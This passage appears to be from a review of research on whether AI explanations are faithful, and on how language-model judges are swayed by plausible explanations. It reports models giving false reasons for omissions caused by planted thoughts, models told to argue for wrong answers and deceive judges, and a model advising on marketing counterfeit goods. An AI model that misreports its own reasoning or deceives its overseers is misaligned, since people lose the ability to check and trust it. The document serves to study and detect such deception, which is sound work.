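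3. Measure the same distance for the reported highlighting.
4. Treat the highlighting as suspicious if its distance is unusual compared with the stand-ins.

The usefulness check tests whether the highlighting contains enough information to recover the decision. The auditor trains a classifier to predict the decision from the highlighted text, once with the reported highlighting and once with each stand-in's. Unusual accuracy with the reported highlighting is a warning sign. But this check can miss systematic deception. If the bank always halves the weight of one feature, the classifier can learn to correct for it and still recover every decision.

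Both checks reliably caught distortions at a k of 0.8 on the film reviews but missed some weaker ones. The consistency check was much better at catching omissions, including small ones.

The published formula for judging what is unusual probably contains a misprint. It divides the spread between the stand-ins by an extra factor of √35, or about 6. If the stand-ins' distances follow a bell curve, an auditor using the printed formula with a 5 per cent cut-off would flag nearly four in five honest models.

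### Why small distortions are hard to see

Two honest models can make the same decisions and still give a word different weights. A small distortion is hard to tell apart from this ordinary variation. Let *a* be the honest weight of a word in the audited model and *m* be its average weight across the stand-ins. Without deception, the squared distance between the reported weight and *m* is (a − m)².

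The deceiver reports (1 + U)a instead of a, where U is a random number spread evenly between −k and k. The average of U is 0 and the average of U² is k²/3. The expected squared distance is therefore

E[((1 + U)a − m)²] = (a − m)² + a²k²/3

The first term is ordinary variation, and the second is what the deception adds. For example, a word might have an honest weight of 0.30 and an average weight of 0.20.

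| Strength of distortion (k) | Ordinary variation | Added by the deception | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0012 | 0.0112 |
| 0.5 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0175 |
| 0.8 | 0.0100 | 0.0192 | 0.0292 |

If the distances for honest stand-ins typically range from 0.005 to 0.015, the weakest distortion falls well within that range and the strongest is about twice its upper limit. An auditor who knows little about the audited model has to try a wider variety of stand-ins, which increases the ordinary variation, so more distortions fall within it. The researchers found that detection was harder when the stand-ins differed in both design and training data than when they differed only in training data.

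When an explanation omits a word, the word's reported weight is zero, so the squared distance is m². If the honest weights equal the averages, hiding two words with weights of 0.1 each adds 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while hiding one word with a weight of 0.2 adds 0.04. The same total weight is therefore easier to hide when it is spread over many minor words.

### Whether people noticed

The researchers also recruited 200 people online and showed each of them 25 classified film reviews with highlighting. Some reviews carried the classifier's real label, while others carried the opposite label with highlighting that supported it. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct. The researchers removed people who answered too quickly or always gave the same answer, which left 140.

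Mean agreement was 3.74 for the real labels and 3.58 for the altered ones, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). On average, people leaned towards accepting the altered labels, even though the highlighting came without the persuasive wording a language model could add.

Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people. The study had no group without highlighting, so it cannot show how much the highlighting contributed. Some altered labels may also have been correct, because the classifier was wrong about 13 per cent of reviews and reversing a wrong label makes it right. Unless the researchers screened those reviews out, participants would have been right to agree with about one altered label in eight.

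The classifiers in all these experiments were small networks based on a 2014 design, far simpler than a modern language model. The detectors also compare numerical weights, which a written explanation does not have. To test a written explanation, researchers have to look at what it implies about the model's other answers.

### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation has high simulatability if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on other inputs. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient with heart disease and explains the diagnosis. An observer reads the case and the diagnosis, then predicts the model's diagnosis for a slightly different patient. The observer predicts again after reading the explanation. If the explanation correctly describes how the model reaches its diagnoses, the second prediction should be right more often. Researchers can check both predictions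 against the model's actual answer, so they don't need experts to label explanations as faithful.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, which covered medical diagnosis, income, employees leaving their jobs, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, such as age or type of chest pain. Five language models acted as observers, four of which were among the 18 tested.

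A simple difference in accuracy would penalise explanations of models that are already easy to predict, because little room for improvement remains. The researchers therefore divided the difference by the largest improvement possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the net share of the observers' errors that the explanations removed. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the explanations made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, the observers' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.05 per cent, so the gain was 9.55 / 27.5, or about 0.35.

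| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Very small models did worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently do better. Inconsistency also limited the scores, since nobody can reliably predict a model that answers the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated that even a perfect observer would reach only 77.8 per cent for Qwen 3 32B, whose measured gain was 35.6 per cent.

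### When explanations made predictions worse

On the moral dilemmas, however, the average gain was only 6 per cent, and the gain was negative for every Gemma 3 model and the two smallest Qwen 3 models. The worst reported figure was −30.4 per cent for Gemma 3 12B: reading its explanations increased the observers' errors by nearly a third.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers on each side were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. An observer who believed the explanation would have expected it to continue straight. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

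Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. About 15 per cent of the smallest model's explanations were highly misleading, compared with 6 to 9 per cent of those from the leading commercial models.

The researchers found little sign that models were hiding social bias. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the altered case differed in the person's education or occupation, but not when it differed in race or sex. The models may instead have been poor at describing how they weighed the most relevant facts.

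### What the gain measures

A positive gain does not prove that a model has reported its own reasoning. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer, about nine-tenths of the gain remained. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the gain was 35.9 per cent with the models' own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements.

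The other model had no access to GPT-5's decision process, so most of the benefit must come from information that any competent model could supply, such as which symptoms usually matter in heart disease. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to self-knowledge. This is plausible because the difference appeared in all five model families, but it was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

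Explanations also reduced a common mistake among observers, which was to predict that the model's answer would change when it had stayed the same. One observer, gpt-oss-20b, made it 35 per cent of the time without explanations and 18 per cent with them. The two strongest observers had less to gain and improved by about 5 percentage points, while the other three improved by 11 or 12.

People may gain less than these models did. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question, then predicted its answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. That is about 14 more correct predictions out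 of 700, which could be due to chance. Some of the added confidence may have come from considering the question a second time.

The volunteers' comments suggest why the explanations helped so little. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, volunteers relied on a detail that did not determine the answer. One explanation compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

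Language models that did the same task improved much more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about half for random yes-or-no answers. The improvement in language models is therefore a poor estimate of how much an explanation will help a person.

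### Which kinds of explanation help most

Researchers can also use simulatability to compare highlighting with written reasons. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

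The researchers produced the highlighting with a method that, like LIME, measures the effect of altering the input. They put the most influential sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". In another version, GPT-4o mini rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence.

| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
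|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Influential sentence and words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Fluent rewriting of the evidence | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The ranges cover the three models. A sentence gave the observer some context, but a single word gave almost none. The fluent rewriting performed far worse than the plain template with a sentence, so better prose did not make the evidence more useful. The rewriting may also have dropped some content, since the researchers asked for one concise sentence.

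Reasoning traces helped most, but partly because they contained facts about the passage. A trace from one model also helped the observer predict a different model's answers. Llama 3's traces improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

Some traces may also have given away the answer. In one example, the observer had to predict how a model would answer a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The observer could already read in the trace that the passage did not mention that office, and could infer from this that the model would probably decline to answer.

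Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking for the Qwen 3 models, whose written explanations, averaging 135 words, helped more than their traces, which averaged 722. The best kind of explanation depends on what the observer has to predict. A short statement of which features matter may be enough when the second case differs in one or two features, but a longer trace is more useful when the second question concerns another part of a passage.

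### Unusual behaviour in ordinary requests

Patient records have a fixed list of features, so an explanation has a good chance of mentioning the one that changes, but ordinary requests are less structured. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues searched models' responses to real user prompts for unexpected behaviour, such as a mistake or an invented file name. An AI agent then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. For their evaluation, the researchers sampled 30 responses to each version so that random variation would not mislead them.

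Five observers predicted whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. Explanations from two Qwen models did not improve the observers' predictions.

This result probably differs from that of Mayne and colleagues because of the cases chosen. The search selected for behaviour that was hard to explain, and a long prompt contains many possible causes. Explanations may be fairly informative about routine decisions but still fail on surprising ones, where users need them most.

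Training the models to explain themselves did not solve the problem. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because the explanations contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

The researchers also gave an observer three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled concepts, but none improved the observer's predictions. The tools usually showed both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they almost never showed that one had caused the other. For now, running the edited prompt is a more reliable check. A full investigation with a leading model cost one or two dollars, which is affordable for an important decision but not for every answer a chatbot gives.

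### Planting an influence

Researchers can also insert something that pushes the model towards a particular answer, confirm that the answer changes, and check whether the model's explanation mentions the influence. They know what an honest explanation should include because they introduced the influence themselves.

This test works only if the hint changes the model's answer. Mayne and colleagues argue that such hints will become less useful as models learn to resist them. In *Lie to Me*, however, hints still changed an average of 20 to 45 per cent of answers, depending on which of the 12 reasoning models was tested. Hints about unethically obtained information and hints that appealed to the user's opinion had the strongest effects.

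In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues put the influence in the reasoning trace itself. They asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each question had an item that almost always appeared in the answers, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then started the model's trace with a thought that it should leave that item out, and the model continued from there as if it had written the thought itself.

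Some planted thoughts were extreme and gave hatred of humans as the reason for avoiding Einstein. Others were milder, such as the concern that pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. After the model gave its list, the researchers asked it why the item was missing. They counted an answer as disclosure only if it restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. Another language model scored the answers, and the researchers checked a sample against human judgements.

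| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with the item, no planted thought | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Lists with the item, extreme thought | 26.4% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| Lists with the item, mild thought | 43.6% | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| Disclosure, extreme thought | 5.1% | 17.9% | 1.0% |
| Disclosure, mild thought | 35.3% | 70.9% | 14.2% |

The first three rows show that the trace strongly influenced the answer. The last two show that the models usually gave another reason when asked. One common reply was that the list favoured scientists who worked mostly in the twentieth century. Qwen3-235B was a partial exception, since it disclosed most of the mild thoughts but few of the extreme ones.

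Some of these disclosure rates may be too low. The paper says the follow-up question was for lists that had changed, but it also reports 30,000 follow-ups, which is the total number of lists with a planted thought. If the researchers questioned the model about every list, they sometimes asked why Einstein was missing from a list that included him. DeepSeek-R1 kept the item in 43.6 per cent of its lists after a mild thought. If none of those lists counted as disclosure, its rate for the lists that changed would be about 63 per cent instead of 35. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme thoughts only from 5 to 7 per cent.

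The instructions may also have mattered. In a case study, the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 that its thinking section was private and users could not see it without permission. A model could reasonably take that as a reason to leave the thought out of its reply. It is unclear from the paper whether the main experiment used the same instruction.

Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-8B's internal activity during the false explanations partly matched patterns associated with sycophancy and dishonesty. But the correlations they highlight, up to 0.56 for sycophancy, are the highest among the 50 topics, and the main results give no comparable figure for honest explanations. The replies were certainly misleading, but the evidence that the models misled on purpose is much weaker.

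### Admitting an influence that did not matter

A high disclosure rate can be misleading too, because a model could cite the hint as its reason every time. A good test therefore includes cases where the hint was present but made no difference. Karvonen and colleagues did this with posts from a web forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The user added an opinion, such as "I'm pretty sure the poster is not the asshole", and the model gave its verdict. In half of the cases the opinion had changed the verdict, and in the other half it agreed with the verdict the model would have given anyway.

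| Source of the explanation | Blamed the opinion when it changed the verdict | Blamed it when it made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain itself | 84% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained to explain itself | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside observer | 100% | 100% |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's disclosure rate from 1 to 84 per cent, but only because the model went from almost never blaming the opinion to nearly always blaming it. Its d′, shown in the last column, was about 0.1. The larger Qwen model had the lowest disclosure rate of the three that blamed the opinion at all, but it was the only one that could distinguish the cases to any useful extent, with a d′ of about 0.8.

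Hao and colleagues had no equivalent control for false admissions. This matters less in their experiment because the expected item appeared in more than 99 per cent of the ordinary lists, so when it was missing, the planted thought was almost certainly the cause.

Even a well-controlled test covers only the influence the researchers chose to study. A model's explanations might always mention when a user's opinion affected the answer, but never mention the model's bias towards the first option in a list.

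### Faithful explanations of wrong answers

All these methods test whether an explanation matches the model's behaviour, not whether the model is right. In one of the mistakes that Karvonen and colleagues investigated, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain animation code with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, "max", then adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma wrongly described the range as 2 to 9.

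Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the two values "a" and "b". Removing the surrounding code made little difference. Gemma had evidently relied on the original names, which suggest a maximum and a minimum, even though it often worked through the individual steps correctly.

Suppose Gemma had explained that the result must lie between the values because they are called "max" and "min". That explanation would have been faithful. An observer could have used it to predict that renaming the values would change the answer, and a test that planted the names to influence the model would have counted the explanation as an honest admission of that influence. But the answer would still have been wrong, and the explanation would have persuaded many readers who do not write code. Someone would have to run the function or do the arithmetic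 to catch the mistake.

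## Using language models to judge explanations

Nobody can check every answer a popular chatbot gives, so developers often use another language model as a judge. The judge receives the question, the answer and usually the explanation, and it accepts or rejects the answer, normally without an answer key.

If a judge can work out the answer for itself, it can compare that answer with the one the explanation supports. Otherwise, it is in much the same position as a reader without medical training who asks a chatbot about a symptom, because it has little to go on except an explanation that presents only one side.

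### Models misled by other models

The early experiments used models that are now very old. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 write more than 10,000 explanations, with instructions to argue that right exam answers were wrong and wrong ones were right. The same four models then judged the answers with and without the explanations.

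GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70 per cent to 20, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It fell this far even though some of the explanations did not argue for the wrong verdict. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, the Llama models had refused to argue for it in about 5 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 16 per cent. The more capable models were misled only slightly less. The bare statement "this answer is correct" (or "incorrect") misled the smallest Llama model more than any argument did, but misled GPT-3.5 much less. The judge's instructions stated that "the explanation justifies the answer", which may have exaggerated all of these effects.

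In *Large Language Models as Misleading Assistants in Conversation*, Hou, Shi and colleagues (2024) had one model answer a multiple-choice question about a passage it could not see. The model could ask a few questions of an assistant, GPT-4, which had the passage and an answer key. When GPT-4 played both roles and the assistant was honest, the model answering got 88 per cent right. This fell to 81 per cent when the researchers told the assistant to lie subtly, and to 65 per cent when they gave the assistant a wrong answer labelled as correct.

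The assistant that did the most damage had not been instructed to deceive. Hou and colleagues suggest that safety training made GPT-4 bad at lying. The lying assistant also had the right answer, and its hints may have partly revealed it. Giving the questioner an excerpt of the passage reduced the larger drop from 23 points to 15. The questioner still did better with the worst assistant than alone, when it got only 31 per cent right.

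### The JUPE benchmark

In both experiments, researchers set out to make a model argue for something false. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* whether ordinary explanations have the same effect. Their benchmark, JUPE, contains 250 questions about images, such as medical scans, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there.

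GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of the questions, getting 84 right and 96 wrong. The other 70 are easy questions, for which it wrote wrong answers on purpose. The image, question and answer never change, so any change in the verdict must come from the text shown beside them (or from chance). For the 180 main questions, that text was one of the following:

- nothing
- a plain justification of 80 to 100 words
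- the reasoning trace that GPT-5.4 mini wrote along with the answer
- a persuasive rewriting of that trace, using one of 41 techniques such as compliments, threats or expert endorsement
- a vacuous paragraph, which mentions "several key visual elements" but never names one
- a mismatched trace, taken from a different question in the same field

Fourteen judges rated each answer as definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. Cai and colleagues counted the first two ratings as rejections and reported how often the judges rejected wrong answers and right ones. The formulas for d′ (discrimination) and c (the criterion) use acceptance rates, so the figures need converting. The hit rate is 1 minus the share of right answers rejected, and the false-alarm rate is 1 minus the share of wrong answers rejected. Since z(1 − p) = −z(p), the formulas become

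d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of right answers rejected)]

Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers and 23.3 per cent of right ones. The z values are −0.192 and −0.729, which give a sensitivity (d′) of 0.54 and a criterion (c) of −0.46. With a plain justification, the judges rejected 29.7 per cent of wrong answers and 12.6 per cent of right ones. The z values are then −0.533 and −1.146, so d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84.

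| Text beside the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.62 | −0.88 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |
| Vacuous paragraph | 45.5% | 25.1% | 0.56 | −0.39 |
| Mismatched trace | 74.5% | 54.0% | 0.56 | +0.38 |

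The text shifted the judges' criterion substantially but barely changed their discrimination, which was poor throughout. Cai and colleagues also calculated both measures for each judge separately and then averaged them, with much the same result. On average, a plain justification lowered the criterion, c, by 0.39 and raised discrimination, d′, by 0.04 (95 per cent interval −0.16 to +0.26), so a modest change in discrimination in either direction is still possible.

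Plausible explanations changed the judges' verdicts even when the answer was not a close call. When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36 to 39 per cent of the time with a plausible explanation and 10 per cent of the time with the vacuous paragraph.

### Why accuracy hid the damage

The judges' overall accuracy fell slightly, from 58.3 per cent to between 56.4 and 56.7 per cent. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers and about 9 more of the 84 right ones, a net loss of three correct verdicts in 180.

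A judge's accuracy can rise while it gets worse at catching errors. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had language models judge 500 answers to school mathematics problems, of which 470 were right. When the small model Qwen3-8B saw the reasoning behind each answer, its accuracy rose from 75 to 95 per cent because it accepted almost every answer. It accepted 12 of the 30 wrong answers without the reasoning and 26 with it.

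The shift also distorts evaluations that use the judge's verdicts as a score. In JUPE, GPT-5.4 mini answered 47 per cent of the main questions correctly. The judges accepted about 67 per cent of its answers when they saw no explanation and 78 per cent when they saw a plain justification. A developer relying on these verdicts would conclude that the model had improved by 11 points, although its answers were the same.

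### What in the text moved the judges

The vacuous paragraph made the judges slightly stricter, so the presence of text alone does not explain the shift. The paragraph ends by expressing only "moderate confidence", which may account for the strictness. The mismatched trace made every judge much stricter about both right and wrong answers, which is reasonable when an explanation about Tajikistan's disease burden is attached to an unrelated question. Together, the controls suggest that the judges responded to reasons that supported the particular answer.

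Adding rhetoric to those reasons did not further reduce the rejection of wrong answers. One plain justification, based on the right-hand end of a chart, is that Pakistan's line is lowest, with Ethiopia's just above it. A persuasive version makes the same points but appeals to "the same straightforward standard everyone would agree on". Three language models rated how much rhetoric each of the 41 techniques had added, and the ratings had no correlation with the drop in rejections. Threats, the most rhetorical technique, lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 15.2 points, compared with 14.4 for packing in information, the least rhetorical.

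However, the persuasive texts were fairly mild. The instructions required them to keep the original evidence and stay within 100 words, and even the most rhetorical technique averaged only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Heavier rhetoric might work better, or it might backfire.

In a second test, with 12 judges and 120 questions about everyday photographs, a plain justification cut the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers from 73.0 to 57.5 per cent. Drawing a red box around the object named in the answer cut it further, to 50.3 per cent. The box correctly showed that the object was in the photograph, but this was no evidence that the object answered the question.

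Explanations also seem to mislead judges more when they appear in the same response as the answer, as they usually do in a chatbot's reply. Most of the tests put the answer and the explanation in separate fields. When the researchers merged the two for six of the judges, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100, compared with about 14 points before.

### Which judges resisted

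The eight judges with freely downloadable weights did worst. When they saw an explanation, their rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. The rate fell by between 4 and 13 points for four of the six commercial judges and rose for the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: no explanation | With plain justification | Right answers rejected: no explanation | With plain justification |
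|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.5% | 67.7% | 9.5% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.1% | 38.5% | 22.6% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 27.1% | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 41.7% | 10.4% | 19.0% | 4.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the best judge to begin with, and no kind of plausible explanation affected it much. GPT-5.6 Luna improved on both right and wrong answers, which raised its d′ by 0.50. But the vacuous paragraph also raised it by 0.29, so much of the gain may have been unrelated to the reasons given. On the everyday photographs, a plain justification lowered Luna's rate of rejecting wrong answers by about 4 points, compared with an average drop of 15.5.

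Persuasive explanations can mislead judges even when they know the answer, though less often. The judges could answer only about half of the main questions themselves, compared with 93 per cent of the 70 easy ones. On the easy questions, they rejected 84 per cent of the planted wrong answers without an explanation and 77 per cent with a persuasive one. This seven-point drop is roughly half the drop on the main set. Since the easy set contains no right answers, it cannot show whether the explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers in general or less able to tell right answers from wrong ones.

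Cai and colleagues ran the commercial judges at the lowest reasoning setting each company offered. The same models might be harder to mislead at higher settings.

### What the mitigations achieved

The researchers also tried adding one sentence to the judge's instructions. The table gives averages for ten judges that saw persuasive explanations. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.6 Luna was among them.

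| Added instruction | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no explanation shown) | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| None | 24.4% | 11.3% | 0.52 | −0.95 |
| Be conservative in accepting the answer | 30.4% | 14.3% | 0.55 | −0.79 |
| Determine your own answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% | 0.51 | −0.86 |
| The explanation may bias you | 25.3% | 11.7% | 0.53 | −0.93 |
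| The explanation may be persuasive | 25.2% | 11.2% | 0.55 | −0.94 |
| Summarize the explanation first | 24.2% | 11.8% | 0.49 | −0.94 |

The paper reports that the conservative instruction raised the rejection rate for wrong answers from 24.4 to 30.4 per cent, a relative increase of 25 per cent. This recovered 6 of the 16 percentage points by which the explanations had lowered the rate. Warnings about bias or persuasion had almost no effect.

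Even the conservative instruction mostly shifted the judges' criterion back towards rejecting answers. It worked best on Gemma 3 12B, raising the share of wrong answers it rejected from 26 to 48.5 per cent. But the share of right answers it rejected also rose, from 10 to 25 per cent, and its d′ stayed at 0.64. A stricter judge may still be worth having if accepting an error would do serious harm. The instruction had no effect on InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to test it on the judge they plan to use.

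The instruction to solve the problem first was poorly tested, because the next sentence of the prompt limited the judge's output to its final verdict. Most judges therefore had no space to work out a solution. Gemini 3 Flash still improved with the instruction, rejecting 37 per cent of wrong answers instead of 31, while its rejection of right answers stayed at about 5 per cent.

### Judges that grow stricter

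Judges of plain text lean towards acceptance, as most of the JUPE judges do. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that 60 to 65 per cent of its three best small judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers. Tu and colleagues found that stronger judges can lean towards rejection when they see a reasoning trace. In their test, Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions, 116 of them correctly, and each judge saw the answers with and without Qwen's reasoning.

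The paper defines each error rate as a share of either the wrong answers or the right answers, but the published figures add up only if they are shares of all answers. The table below converts them.

| Judge | Trace shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 84% | 50% | 1.02 | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 96% | 86% | 0.65 | −1.39 |
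| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 91% | 45% | 1.49 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 75% | 23% | 1.40 | +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 91% | 29% | 1.88 | −0.37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 56% | 8% | 1.59 | +0.64 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence, since Claude's accuracy rose from 76 to 84 per cent when it saw the reasoning. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so almost any judge would have gained accuracy by rejecting more answers. Claude also began to reject 44 per cent of the right answers, and its d′, which measures how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones, did not rise. Seeing a weak model's rambling reasoning seems to have made Claude more likely to reject any answer from that model, right or wrong.

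That tendency to reject answers depended on which model wrote the trace. When the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1 supplied the answers and reasoning, every judge became more likely to accept wrong answers. In a separate experiment, the researchers inserted true but irrelevant facts into the traces, which broke up their flow. Nearly all the judges then rejected more answers, and they rejected still more when the inserted facts were false. The judges therefore responded to false content but also penalized clumsy writing that contained no error.

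### Judges that flag nearly everything

A judge that is biased towards finding problems can make the opposite mistake to most of the judges in JUPE. Blasilli and Angelini (2026), in *True (VIS) Lies*, gave 16 models 2,336 tweets about COVID-19, each with a chart and a caption. Earlier researchers had labelled half of the charts as misleading, for reasons such as a truncated axis or cherry-picked dates. People made these charts, but the task resembles judging an explanation because the model has to decide whether a plausible presentation supports a false conclusion.

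Gemma 3 27B flagged 99.7 per cent of the misleading charts (its recall). Only 50.2 per cent of the charts it flagged were misleading (its precision), which implies that it also flagged about 99 per cent of the sound charts. Its scores were therefore close to those of a program that flags every chart, which would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

GPT-5.4 did best, with a recall of 0.863 and a precision of 0.564, but it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the sound charts. Blasilli and Angelini summarize performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement with the labels. The coefficient ranged from 0.04 to 0.23 across the 16 models when the prompt also asked about rhetorical techniques.

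High recall doesn't show that a model can tell misleading material from sound material unless the test includes both. The researchers ran the models on a second collection of 130 charts, all misleading, and Gemma had the highest recall, at 0.992. They dismiss that result as a product of Gemma's bias but treat GPT-5.4's recall of 0.923 as real detection. GPT-5.4 had flagged many sound charts in the first collection, so some of its score probably comes from the same bias.

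The models' explanations did not help distinguish correct flags from incorrect ones. When the researchers mapped the explanations by meaning, those for misleading and sound charts formed a single cluster, arranged mainly by the subject of the chart.

JUPE also tested both of these models. When shown a plain justification, Gemma 3 27B rejected only 30 per cent of wrong answers, and GPT-5.4 rejected 27 per cent. Neither model is lenient or strict in general. JUPE asked the models whether the answer was correct, while the chart instructions warned of possible "distortions, manipulations, or design choices that misrepresent the data". The materials differed too, so we cannot attribute the difference to the wording alone, but a developer who measures a judge's criterion on one task should not assume it will hold on another.

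### What to ask the judge

The wording of the question can also help a model tell misleading explanations from sound ones. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of refusals by systems with fixed rules, such as those for American public housing. One family had too much in savings and owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. Gemma 4 12B correctly explained that the family's assets were over the limit, but if the family spent its savings and reapplied, it would be refused again because it still owned the home.

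Where several rules apply, explanations often mislead applicants even when they state a true reason. In 37 per cent of the explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, the applicant could not have succeeded by changing only what the explanation cited. Judge models asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly all the explanations, good and bad. When Arunkumar V asked a strong judge model whether acting on the explanation would work, its verdicts closely matched the result computed from the rules.

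The judge can answer the first question by checking the explanation against the one rule it mentions. The second question requires the judge to apply the rules to the family's new situation, where the home still counts against them. The judge also had an advantage over JUPE's judges because the outcome followed entirely from written rules, with no scan or photograph to interpret.

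## Using the model's own confidence as a warning sign

A judge model has only the text to evaluate. The model that wrote the text can sometimes provide more information, because a model's own probabilities often separate its right answers from its wrong ones better than readers do. If a model argues for an answer it would rate as false, a developer may be able to catch this by asking for the rating. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Confidently Deceptive*.

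### Belief and commitment

Each model in the study answered a question, defended its answer and then gave it two ratings. Belief is how likely the answer is to be factually correct, however persuasive it sounds. Commitment is how firmly the model could defend the answer if someone challenged it, whether or not it is true. Both ratings use ten categories, which the researchers converted to numbers from 0.05 to 0.95. They then calculated

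belief–commitment gap = commitment − belief

Suppose a model recommends a treatment. It rates the recommendation "very likely incorrect", a belief of 0.15, but reports a "very strong defense", a commitment of 0.75. The gap is 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60. With the same commitment but a belief of 0.85, the gap would be −0.10.

In one of the study's scenarios, Qwen3-32B was asked to advertise a counterfeit luxury item so that customers would think it was authentic. Qwen suggested describing the item's luxurious look without naming a brand. It rated its commitment at 0.75 and its belief at 0.05.

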